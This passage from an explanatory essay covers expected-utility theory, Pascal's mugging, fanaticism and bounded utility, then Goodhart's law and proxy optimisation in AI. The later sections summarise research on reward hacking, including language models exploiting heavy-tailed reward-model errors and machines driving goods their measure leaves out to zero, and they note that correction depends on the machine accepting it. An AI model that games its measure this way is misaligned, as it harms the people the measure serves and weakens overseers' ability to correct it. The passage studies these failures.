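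The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not for long, so their luck may never even out. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, grants that this has some force when people are deciding about their own lives, but replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, whose luck can even out across them all although no individual's does.

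This works for moderately long odds. If a thousand donors each fund a separate project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one project succeeds. But at odds of one in 10^100, everyone on Earth could gamble all their lives and almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson thinks the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would restore the average, but few people would want their charitable giving to depend on that possibility.

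### What the expected-utility theorem proves

A better answer to the reader's question does not rely on repetition. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, even in a single decision. The conditions, or axioms, are:

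1. **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B still does so after both options gain the same chance of leading to some third result instead.

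The proof uses the person's own choices to build the utility function. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. If the person finds some middling outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. The axioms guarantee that these numbers also rank every other gamble correctly. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

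The theorem leaves open what the person values. A miser, a saint and a stamp collector can all satisfy the axioms. So can a rescuer who saves the 400 because the extra 100 lives add little to his utility. The theorem therefore supports multiplying utilities by probabilities, but it does not show that utility is proportional to the number of lives saved.

*On expected utility, part 2*, by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher sympathetic to the theory, gives the example of a gardener who would like to go for a walk but has heard that deer may come and eat the garden. Staying at home makes sense if the chance of deer is 1% and the garden is worth 150 walks, or if the chance is 10% and the garden is worth 15. The theory doesn't determine which pair of numbers is right, but it does limit what the gardener can consistently choose next. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of deer, for example, should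 not bet on deer at odds that only make sense at 10%.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that break the independence axiom and that many people nevertheless find reasonable. In the usual dollar version, a lottery has 100 equally likely tickets. People choose first between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
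|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose the certain $1 million in A over B, but prefer D's 10% chance of $5 million to C's 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both choices. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of the two prizes, and let winning nothing have a utility of 0. Choosing A over B means that *u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5). Choosing D over C means that 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1).

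The table shows why the choices are inconsistent. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the inconsistent choices himself, changed his mind after arranging the prizes this way. Yudkowsky also considers the pattern a mistake and attributes it to the brain's inability to multiply.

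Allais thought the choices were rational. One defence is that somebody who draws ticket 1 after choosing B will regret giving up a guaranteed million, while somebody who draws it after choosing D would probably have won nothing anyway. If this regret is part of the outcome, "nothing" is worse under B than under D, and the two choices no longer conflict. But if people may redescribe outcomes whenever their choices look inconsistent, the axioms rule out very little.

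### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that together guarantee them a loss. The simplest kind exploits circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers a plum to an apple, a pear to a plum and an apple to a pear. Starting with an apple, they pay a cent to swap it for a plum, a second cent to swap the plum for a pear and a third to get the apple back. They end up where they started, but three cents poorer.

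People who make Allais's choices can lose in a similar way:

1. Someone holds option C and pays a dollar to swap it for D, which they prefer.
2. The organiser reveals only whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is not, both options pay nothing and the dollar is gone.
3. If it is, D now offers ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million, while C would pay $1 million for certain. If certainty attracts the person here as it did in the choice between A and B, they pay a second dollar to swap back to C.

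Whichever ticket wins, the person ends up with what C would have paid, minus one or two dollars, so we can recognise the loss without calculating an average. This also answers a complaint from the 2008 discussion. A reader there said that the argument that inconsistent people can expect lower utility over time was circular, because it measured the loss by expected utility.

The pump works only on somebody who swaps back at the third step. Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen, have argued that a rational person can make a plan at the start and stick to it. Lara Buchak (2013) developed a theory that allows Allais's choices. It assigns utilities to outcomes in the ordinary way but adds a risk function, which adjusts the weight of each probability. Suppose the function squares probabilities, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2. A then scores 1. B has a 99%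 chance of paying at least $1 million and a 10% chance of adding a second unit of utility, so it scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. C scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and D scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. Someone with this risk function therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais's subjects do.

The money pumps therefore show that a person who departs from expected utility and decides one step at a time can lose money for nothing, but not that every cautious person is irrational.

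### Why one might accept a 99% chance of failure

Carlsmith discusses the choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000, the same odds as in the textbook example of two charities. Someone who takes the gamble only once will almost certainly save no one. Carlsmith answers this worry by arguing that a small probability is just a larger one seen from further back.

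He begins with coin tosses. Most people would choose a toss that saves five lives on heads over saving one life for certain. Many would also choose a toss that saves 15 on heads over saving five for certain. Another gamble saves 15 people if two coins both land heads, and nobody otherwise. It fails 75% of the time, but if the first coin lands heads, what remains is the toss for 15 lives, which these people already prefer to saving five for certain. Someone who would accept both of the earlier tosses should therefore also prefer the two-coin gamble to saving one person for certain.

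If a person is always indifferent between saving some number of lives for certain and a coin toss that saves either twice as many or none, then after seven doublings they are also indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and saves more people, so it must be better than saving one life for certain.

Carlsmith also reaches this conclusion without any chain. In his example, 1,000 people are drowning. Saving one at random gives each a 0.1% chance of living, and the gamble gives each a 1% chance, so they all want the rescuer to gamble. This is his most persuasive argument, because refusing would make each person ten times less likely to survive.

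A serious weakness of the argument from coin tosses is that nothing in it stops the chain at seven tosses. A person who accepted every double-or-nothing offer would also have to accept a hundred tosses, which leave less than one chance in 10^30 of saving anyone. Carlsmith acknowledges that if utility has no upper limit, this kind of reasoning leads to accepting any odds for a large enough prize. He calls this a red flag and says it is one reason he is interested in utility functions with a limit.

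### Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game

Yudkowsky described the best-known example of such an offer in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of eternal happiness justifies religious belief. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10 quadrillion that this is true, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

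It is sensible to assign lower probabilities to larger promises, since they are harder to keep and more tempting to invent. But to stop the expected value from growing, the probability has to fall at least as fast as the prize rises. A mugger can multiply the prize by a trillion with a few more words, and it is hard to explain why doing so should always make the story a trillion times less likely.

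Weighting outcomes by their probability can give implausible results even when everyone knows the exact odds, as the St Petersburg game shows. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 units if this happens on the first toss, and the payment doubles with each further toss. The expected payment is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet three quarters of games pay 4 units or less, and hardly anyone would give up a fortune to play.

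In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If the value of a prize grows with the logarithm of its size, the game is worth only 4 units. But this solves the puzzle only for money. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) note that writers since at least 1934 have rebuilt the game by raising the prizes until their utility doubles each time, which is always possible if utility has no limit.

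The rebuilt game violates a principle that is very hard to give up. Every possible prize is finite but the game's expected utility is infinite, so the game is better than each of its results. A player who had just won a million units would want to exchange them for a new game, and so would a player who had won any other amount. Playing again therefore seems better however the last game turned out, even though the two games are identical.

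### Doubling the Earth or losing it

In an interview recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put a related bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to effective altruism. With 51% probability a second Earth appears somewhere else, and with 49% probability everything disappears. The player can then bet again, double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected total by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a person who maximises the expected total plays every time:

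| Rounds played | Total if every round succeeds | Chance of having anything left | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Earths | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 Earths | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 Earths | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 Earths | 1.4 in a million | 1.49 |

After 20 rounds, almost all of the expected gain comes from a run of luck that happens about once in 700,000 attempts. There is no best time to stop, because one more round always raises the expected total, but a person who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. The long-run argument for multiplying does not apply here, because it assumes that gains in some rounds make up for losses in others, and in this game one loss wipes out all earlier gains and ends play.

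In the transcript of *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He had two reservations about the bet. A second Earth in the same universe might not double the value, because people could have colonised that planet anyway, and in practice one would have to ask how anyone knew the odds. He then agreed to treat the bet as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated bets would lead to nonexistence, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

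That outcome is possible, and the table gives its probability. His answer correctly described what risk neutrality implies. Most people are shocked that he did not treat this implication as a reason to doubt the theory.

FTX collapsed ten months later, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, quoted the exchange again. The transcript records only Bankman-Fried's opinion about an imaginary bet. Showing that this view caused the fraud would require evidence about how he made decisions at FTX, because people commit fraud without any theory of risk, and a risk-neutral person can refuse to take customers' money.

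### Timid, reckless or inconsistent

One response is to drop expected value and find a more moderate rule. Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative has a drawback, using a story that assumes nothing about how to combine values with probabilities. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

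A sensible person might plan to stop after 693 trades, when the chance is still about half. But the next trade also offers ten times as many years for a 0.1% reduction in probability, so refusing it seems as odd as refusing the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory must have at least one of three defects:

- A timid theory lets people pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.
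- A reckless theory requires them to give up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before it without ranking the last above the first.

Buchak's risk function does not solve this problem. Squaring a probability of one in 10 quadrillion reduces it to one in 10^32, but the mugger can offset that by promising more. Giving up transitivity leaves people open to the circular money pump.

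Wilkinson defends what he calls fanaticism, which is much the same as recklessness. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that funding the research seems wrong, but argues that every theory that avoids this conclusion leads to worse ones.

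### Putting a limit on utility

If utility has an upper limit, no prize can make up for sufficiently long odds. Suppose the utility of *x* Earths is *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), which never reaches 1. One Earth has a utility of 0.5, and a 51% chance of two Earths has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.667 = 0.34. The player therefore refuses Cowen's bet in the first round. The player also refuses the mugger, because one chance in 10 quadrillion of even the best possible result has almost no expected utility. A limit also gives the St Petersburg game a finite value and is compatible with all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

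The drawback is that decisions then depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose that *x* now measures all the good in the history of the universe, and that someone can either add 1 unit for certain or take a 30% chance of adding 10. If there was nothing else of value, the certain gain scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.27. If 100 units of good already existed, the certain gain scores 0.9902 and the gamble 0.9904, so the gamble is better. Whether to take a risk today could therefore depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson presses this objection. Limits on the total badness of small harms across many people face a similar difficulty.

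A limit also makes people extremely cautious about good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the limit, the first toss is better, because the extra years in the second count for less than the extra second of misery.

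Some strange long shots remain even when value has a limit. In their example of a utopia, the historical record describes a long and happy past, but historians cannot rule out unlikely conspiracy theories, such as the theory that an earlier generation falsified the record to hide past horrors. If the official history is true, total value is already so near the limit that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to help a handful of people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theories are correct.

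### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. People do much the same when they ignore the small chance of being killed crossing the road. The rule lets them refuse Pascal's mugger without limiting how much happiness or how many lives can matter.

Ignoring small probabilities fails as a general rule. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so someone who ignores anything below one in 100,000 would have to ignore every possible result. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting only the best and worst extremes of each gamble and using them to break ties. But the cut-off is still arbitrary. If it is one in 100,000, a chance just above it of a large enough prize still beats any guaranteed good, while a chance just below it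 of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

Another problem is that a person with this threshold would make opposite choices about the 18th round of Cowen's bet, depending on when they decided. Before the first round, they would accept a plan to play 17 rounds, which has about one chance in 94,000 of success, but reject a plan to play 18. If they survived the 17th round, they would face a 51% chance of doubling everything and would want to continue.

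### Accepting the result

Wilkinson instead accepts the long shots and distrusts the feeling that they are absurd. He cites research in which many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat even 1% as zero, their reaction to a chance of one in 10 quadrillion is poor evidence about what matters.

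Carlsmith's example of the drowning people lends this some support. If a trillion people were drowning, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all would make each of them 1,000 times more likely to survive than if the rescuer saved one at random. The attempt would almost certainly fail, but everyone in danger would want the rescuer to try it. Positronium research is different because its beneficiaries would exist only if it succeeded, so none of them would die if it failed.

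Besides paying muggers, people who accept recklessness must judge some versions of the St Petersburg game to be better than every one of their possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem arises for any reckless theory that keeps transitivity and some very weak principles, not just for expected-value theory. They also show that a reckless person becomes obsessed with infinity. Someone who would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite one would surely give it up for the same chance of an infinite one. Finite benefits would then hardly affect the decision, and the person would choose to save a life instead only if the infinite reward were proven impossible.

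Bankman-Fried raised this difficulty when Cowen asked what would make him doubt utilitarianism. He said the mathematics works while all the numbers are finite, but adding and comparing stop working properly once infinite happiness is possible. He knew of nobody who had thought about the problem and come away satisfied, but he did not think that was a reason to ignore it.

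## Why maximising an imperfect measure can destroy what it was meant to measure

Infinite payoffs cause problems even with a perfect measure of value. In practice nobody has one, and the fourth step of the procedure, taking the maximum, can turn a small error in the measure into an enormous loss.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people or machines aim at it. It takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it:

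- **Regressional.** The measure is true value plus random error, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest error.
- **Extremal.** The measure and the value go together in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones, and the highest scores are usually unusual.
- **Causal.** Someone raises the measure in a way that leaves the value unchanged, as by warming a thermometer instead of the room.
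- **Adversarial.** Other people exploit the measure for their own ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants in order to look more selective.

### Ten units and two goods

Suppose someone has 10 units of effort to divide between two goods, *x* and *y*, and the true value of the result is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling either good adds about 0.69 to the true value, however much of it there already is, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. As either good approaches zero, the true value falls without limit. The best split is 5 units each, which gives 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22.

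A machine that maximises a proxy may choose a very different split:

| Measure maximised | Split (*x*, *y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| ln *x* + ln *y* | (5, 5) | 3.22 |
| 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* | (9, 1) | 2.20 |
| ln *x* | *y* goes to zero | Falls without limit |
| 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* | *y* goes to zero | Falls without limit |

The measure ln *x* leaves out *y*, so by that measure anything spent on *y* is wasted. The measure 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* includes both goods, but maximising it still drives *y* to zero, because moving one unit from *y* to *x* always gains 0.9 and loses 0.1. With 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y*, each unit of *y* counts for more as *y* runs out, so the machine stops moving units from *y* to *x* when *x* is nine times *y*.

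Getting the weights slightly wrong does little harm if the measure has the right shape. Maximising 0.51 ln *x* + 0.49 ln *y* gives a split of (5.1, 4.9), which loses less than a thousandth of a point, but maximising 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* puts everything into *x*. In this example, treating returns as constant is far more dangerous than misjudging how much each good matters.

How hard the machine pushes also matters. Suppose it starts from a split of (1, 9) and gradually raises ln *x*:

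| Split (*x*, *y*) | Proxy, ln *x* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 0 | 2.20 |
| (5, 5) | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| (9.999, 0.001) | 2.30 | −4.61 |

The proxy is an excellent guide for the first half of the optimisation, because *x* really was in short supply. Someone who tested it only between the first two rows would conclude that it worked. But the final gain of 0.01 in the proxy lowers true value by 4.6 points.

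The collapse also depends on how *x* and *y* combine to produce true value. If true value were √*x* + √*y*, the best split would score 4.47, and a machine that ignored *y* would still score 3.16, or 71% of the best score.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) used the term "optimiser's curse" for the tendency of an option chosen for its high score to be worth less than that score, even when the scores are unbiased estimates with random error. Suppose that the options' true values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and that the errors follow a separate bell curve with the same centre and spread. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error. If we know only that the sum is 5, we should expect a true value of 2.5 and an error of 2.5 on average, because both parts have the same distribution.

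The general formula, with *σ*² for the variance (the square of the spread), is:

Expected true value = score × *σ*²(value) ÷ [*σ*²(value) + *σ*²(error)]

If the errors are spread twice as widely as the true values, the fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1/5, so a score of 5 predicts a true value of 1.

Nobody has to be biased for this to happen. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low until someone picks the highest. The more options there are to pick from, the larger the average error in the winner's score. With a spread of 1 for both values and errors:

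| Options compared | Average top score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

This version of the curse leads to disappointment but not disaster. However wide the search, the winner is worth half its score on average, so searching more widely still finds better options. The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average by the formula above, and to shrink unreliable scores more. An option that scores 5 with an error spread of 1 is worth 2.5 on average, while one that scores 4 with an error spread of 0.5 is worth 3.2, so the second is the better choice.

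### Rare but enormous errors

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, which means that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose 9,999 plans out of 10,000 get the right score, and the remaining plan contains a loophole that adds between 100 and 1,000 points. True values still have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. Someone who compares 100 plans has a 99% chance of meeting no loophole, and will usually find a plan worth about 2.5. Someone who compares a million plans will meet about 100 loopholes and choose the plan with roughly the largest bonus. That plan's true value will be about 0 on average, the same as a plan picked at random, so the wider search gives a worse result.

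Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved a related result about language models. Developers often train these models to score well on a second model, called a reward model, that predicts human approval, with a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. If the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a language model can get an arbitrarily high score while staying close to its original behaviour and becoming no more useful. A very rare answer with an enormous score is enough. If the reward model wrongly adds a million points to one answer in a thousand, the average score rises by 1,000 while the other 999 answers stay the same. Pascal's mugger relied on the same arithmetic. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, relaxing the penalty keeps making the model more useful. The errors they measured in real reward models looked light-tailed.

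If errors are independent of true value, choosing the plan with the highest score is never worse on average than choosing at random, because the better of two plans with the same error still scores higher. Choosing the highest score can be worse on average only if bad plans tend to have the largest errors in their favour. This happens in the two-good example, where the machine raises the proxy by using up *y*.

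*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) builds on work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that covers such cases. The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal is, compared with the tail of the goal's own distribution. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful ("benign Goodhart"). As the gap's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless ("weak Goodhart") and then harmful ("strong Goodhart"), and in some cases the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

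From this Maier and colleagues argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a limit on how far they optimise. Their first reason is that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can check the tails or find beforehand the point at which further optimisation does harm. But not knowing how heavy the tails are isn't evidence that they are heavy. They also argue that the gap between the proxy and the true goal can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is plausible for a system with great power over the world, but much less so for one that can only choose between similar answers.

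### What happens to a good that the measure omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalises the case in which the machine ignores *y*. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The person gives a robot a measure that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step until the measure is as high as it can go.

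Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, if an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the measure would not yet be at its maximum.

The second theorem shows when a low level of something is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the incomplete measure ends below that level if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete measure exactly when the possible states above each level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that the world cannot supply enough of one good to make up for an unlimited loss of another.

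The two-good example meets this condition if we treat ln *x* and ln *y* as the attributes; ln *x* can never exceed 2.30, but ln *y* can fall without limit. The condition fails if people can always exchange the goods one for one and true value is *x* + *y*. A robot given only *x* as its goal might then go a billion into debt in *y* to get a billion and ten of *x*, and the total would still be 10.

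The paper's example is milder than the theorem. The designer of a website that ranks posts cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the measure includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The total is then 14.1, which is a serious loss but still 71% of the possible value.

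Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can gain by changing the measure at regular intervals to suit the current state of the world. In the two-good example, someone who noticed *y* running low could tell the machine to raise it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with business contracts. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, so they sign an incomplete contract and expect to renegotiate. Changing the measure works only if the person can recognise the missing good and the machine accepts the correction.

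### When a measure is safe to improve

Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a proxy unhackable if improving its expected score can never reduce the expected true score. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a plan that earns it more points is never worse for the owner. If it gets a point only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

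A measure can also safely ignore differences in value between rooms if those differences are small enough. A measure that counts each room as 1 is unhackable if the kitchen's true value is 2 and the other two rooms' values are 1 and 1.5. If the kitchen is worth 3, the measure ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, although those two rooms are together worth only 2.5.

Their main theorem is that this safety almost disappears when the robot may act at random. If every randomised policy is available (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true measure does, or if one of the two measures rates all policies equally. For example, if the robot that gets nothing for the kitchen always cleans only the attic, it scores 1 and its work is worth 1. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the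 attic with a probability of 90%, it scores 0.9 on average, but its work is worth 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the score and lowers the true value, so a proxy that was safe without randomness is now hackable.

However, "hackable" means only that some improvement in the proxy would be a change for the worse. The measure 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln *y* is hackable because it ranks (9, 1) above (5, 5), yet a machine that maximises it does tolerably well. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a useful definition has to separate reasonable proxies from ones that never had anything to do with the goal. Skalse and colleagues also prove that with a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy other than the trivial ones always exists. The theorem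 therefore rules out a guarantee that covers everything a machine could do, but not a useful measure for a limited set of choices.

### One wrong rating

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate a measure must be to rule out a catastrophe. They call a measure catastrophic if maximising it, whatever the method, reduces human value to the lowest level the world allows.

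Their simplest case has a finite number of possible states, each with a value from 0 to 1. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong rating is enough for a catastrophic measure to exist. The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches:

| Outcome | Human value | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
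| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine rates three outcomes correctly but chooses the fourth, which it rates wrongly. If people regard some states as perfect, and their values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic measure needs one more wrong rating than there are perfect states, because it has to misrate every perfect state as well as the worst one. With a continuous range of states, a catastrophic measure always exists, however small the permitted share of errors. Such a measure can match the true values almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state.

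Another theorem covers measures that include everything people care about but trade the goods off wrongly, like 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*. A state is efficient if nobody could improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. When the range of possible states is bounded, maximising such a measure can push value down to a given level if and only if some efficient state is that bad. A restaurant's machine may use a measure that counts both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers, and still serve as many bad meals as possible. But the theorem guarantees that the machine heads for an efficient state, which in most cases is better than the worst state imaginable.

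Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic measures exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, and they call the spike "not particularly natural". The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on how the errors arise. Suppose that the best of 1,000 states is truly worth 0.9 and that training replaces some randomly chosen ratings with random numbers between 0 and 1. Each wrong rating has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9, so a single error leads the machine to a more or less random state 10% of the time. Ten errors do so 65% of the time, and fifty almost always. With a million states, an error rate of 1% would make this failure practically certain.

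If a measure's errors are small everywhere, maximising it can cause only a small loss. If every rating is within 0.05 of the true value, the best state is rated at most 0.05 too low, and the top-rated state is rated at least as high as that. The top-rated state's own rating is at most 0.05 too high, so its true value is at most 0.1 below the best, however long the machine searches. The theorems about catastrophe all allow the measure to be badly wrong for some states, and a machine that maximises the measure is likely to end up in one of them.

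### Katja Grace's doubts

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that small errors in a machine's values would be fatal. As Carlsmith reports, she observes that Yudkowsky's examples, such as removing boredom or consciousness, are specific kinds of small difference. Each sets an entire component of value to zero, as when the machine ignores *y*. It doesn't follow that value would be lost if every component were slightly off.

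In a 2019 post, Grace compared values to faces. Someone who tried to write down what a face looks like might forget the nostrils, and the result would be horrible. A program that learns from photographs also models faces imperfectly, but the faces it generates usually look fine. She therefore expects learned values to be more accurate than written ones.

The comparison suits a machine that produces typical examples of what it has learned, but it is less reassuring about one that searches for the highest score. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for pictures that image-recognition networks would classify with great confidence, and found many that people could not recognise as anything. The networks were accurate on ordinary photographs but made large errors on these pictures. Grace's argument therefore works best against the claim that any small error is fatal, and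 leaves open whether learned errors stay small when a machine searches hard for high scores.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a measure needs before it is safe to maximise. It considers measures based only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. Such measures are attractive because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

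Marklund and colleagues worry about AI that is competent but has the wrong goal. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random measure would rearrange the world to suit that measure, probably at the expense of everyone in it. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any outcome worse than some threshold between these two.

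Their first theorem gives a lower limit on the information about true value that a safe measure must contain. In the simplest case, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, it is:

Information in bits ≥ (1 ÷ *a*) × *D*

Here *a* is the probability that a capable machine could bring about a given outcome if it tried. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how often the designer wants to get one. The measure has to cover enough safe outcomes that the machine can achieve at least one, because any single outcome the designer names may turn out to be impossible.

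*D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in a million is safe, each is attainable with probability one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result half the time, the formula gives about 9 million bits. That is roughly one megabyte, far less than the text that language models learn from. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a program that manages software, one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the measure might have to cover millions or billions of them, which would make the total hopelessly large. But *D* reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are inconceivably rare. This may be so if an outcome is any arrangement of matter, since almost none of those contain living people.

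The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, because a world that differs from ours only in the position of one chair is about as good as ours. A second theorem assumes the machine can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the machine would still need an enormous amount of information, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to later work. If a few broad rules can exclude most dangerous groups at once, the limit no longer applies.

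Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. It concerns a machine that maximises its measure minus a penalty for moving away from its harmless starting behaviour. For any limit on information, however small, some measure within that limit and some strength of penalty let the machine do better than it would with no information. The only condition is that some of the harmless starting behaviours are sometimes better than others. Limiting movement has the same effect in the two-good example, where a machine that starts at (1, 9) and can move only four units gets the best possible result by maximising the crude measure ln *x*. The theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be, and too weak a penalty again leads to catastrophe.

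### Which assumptions real systems meet

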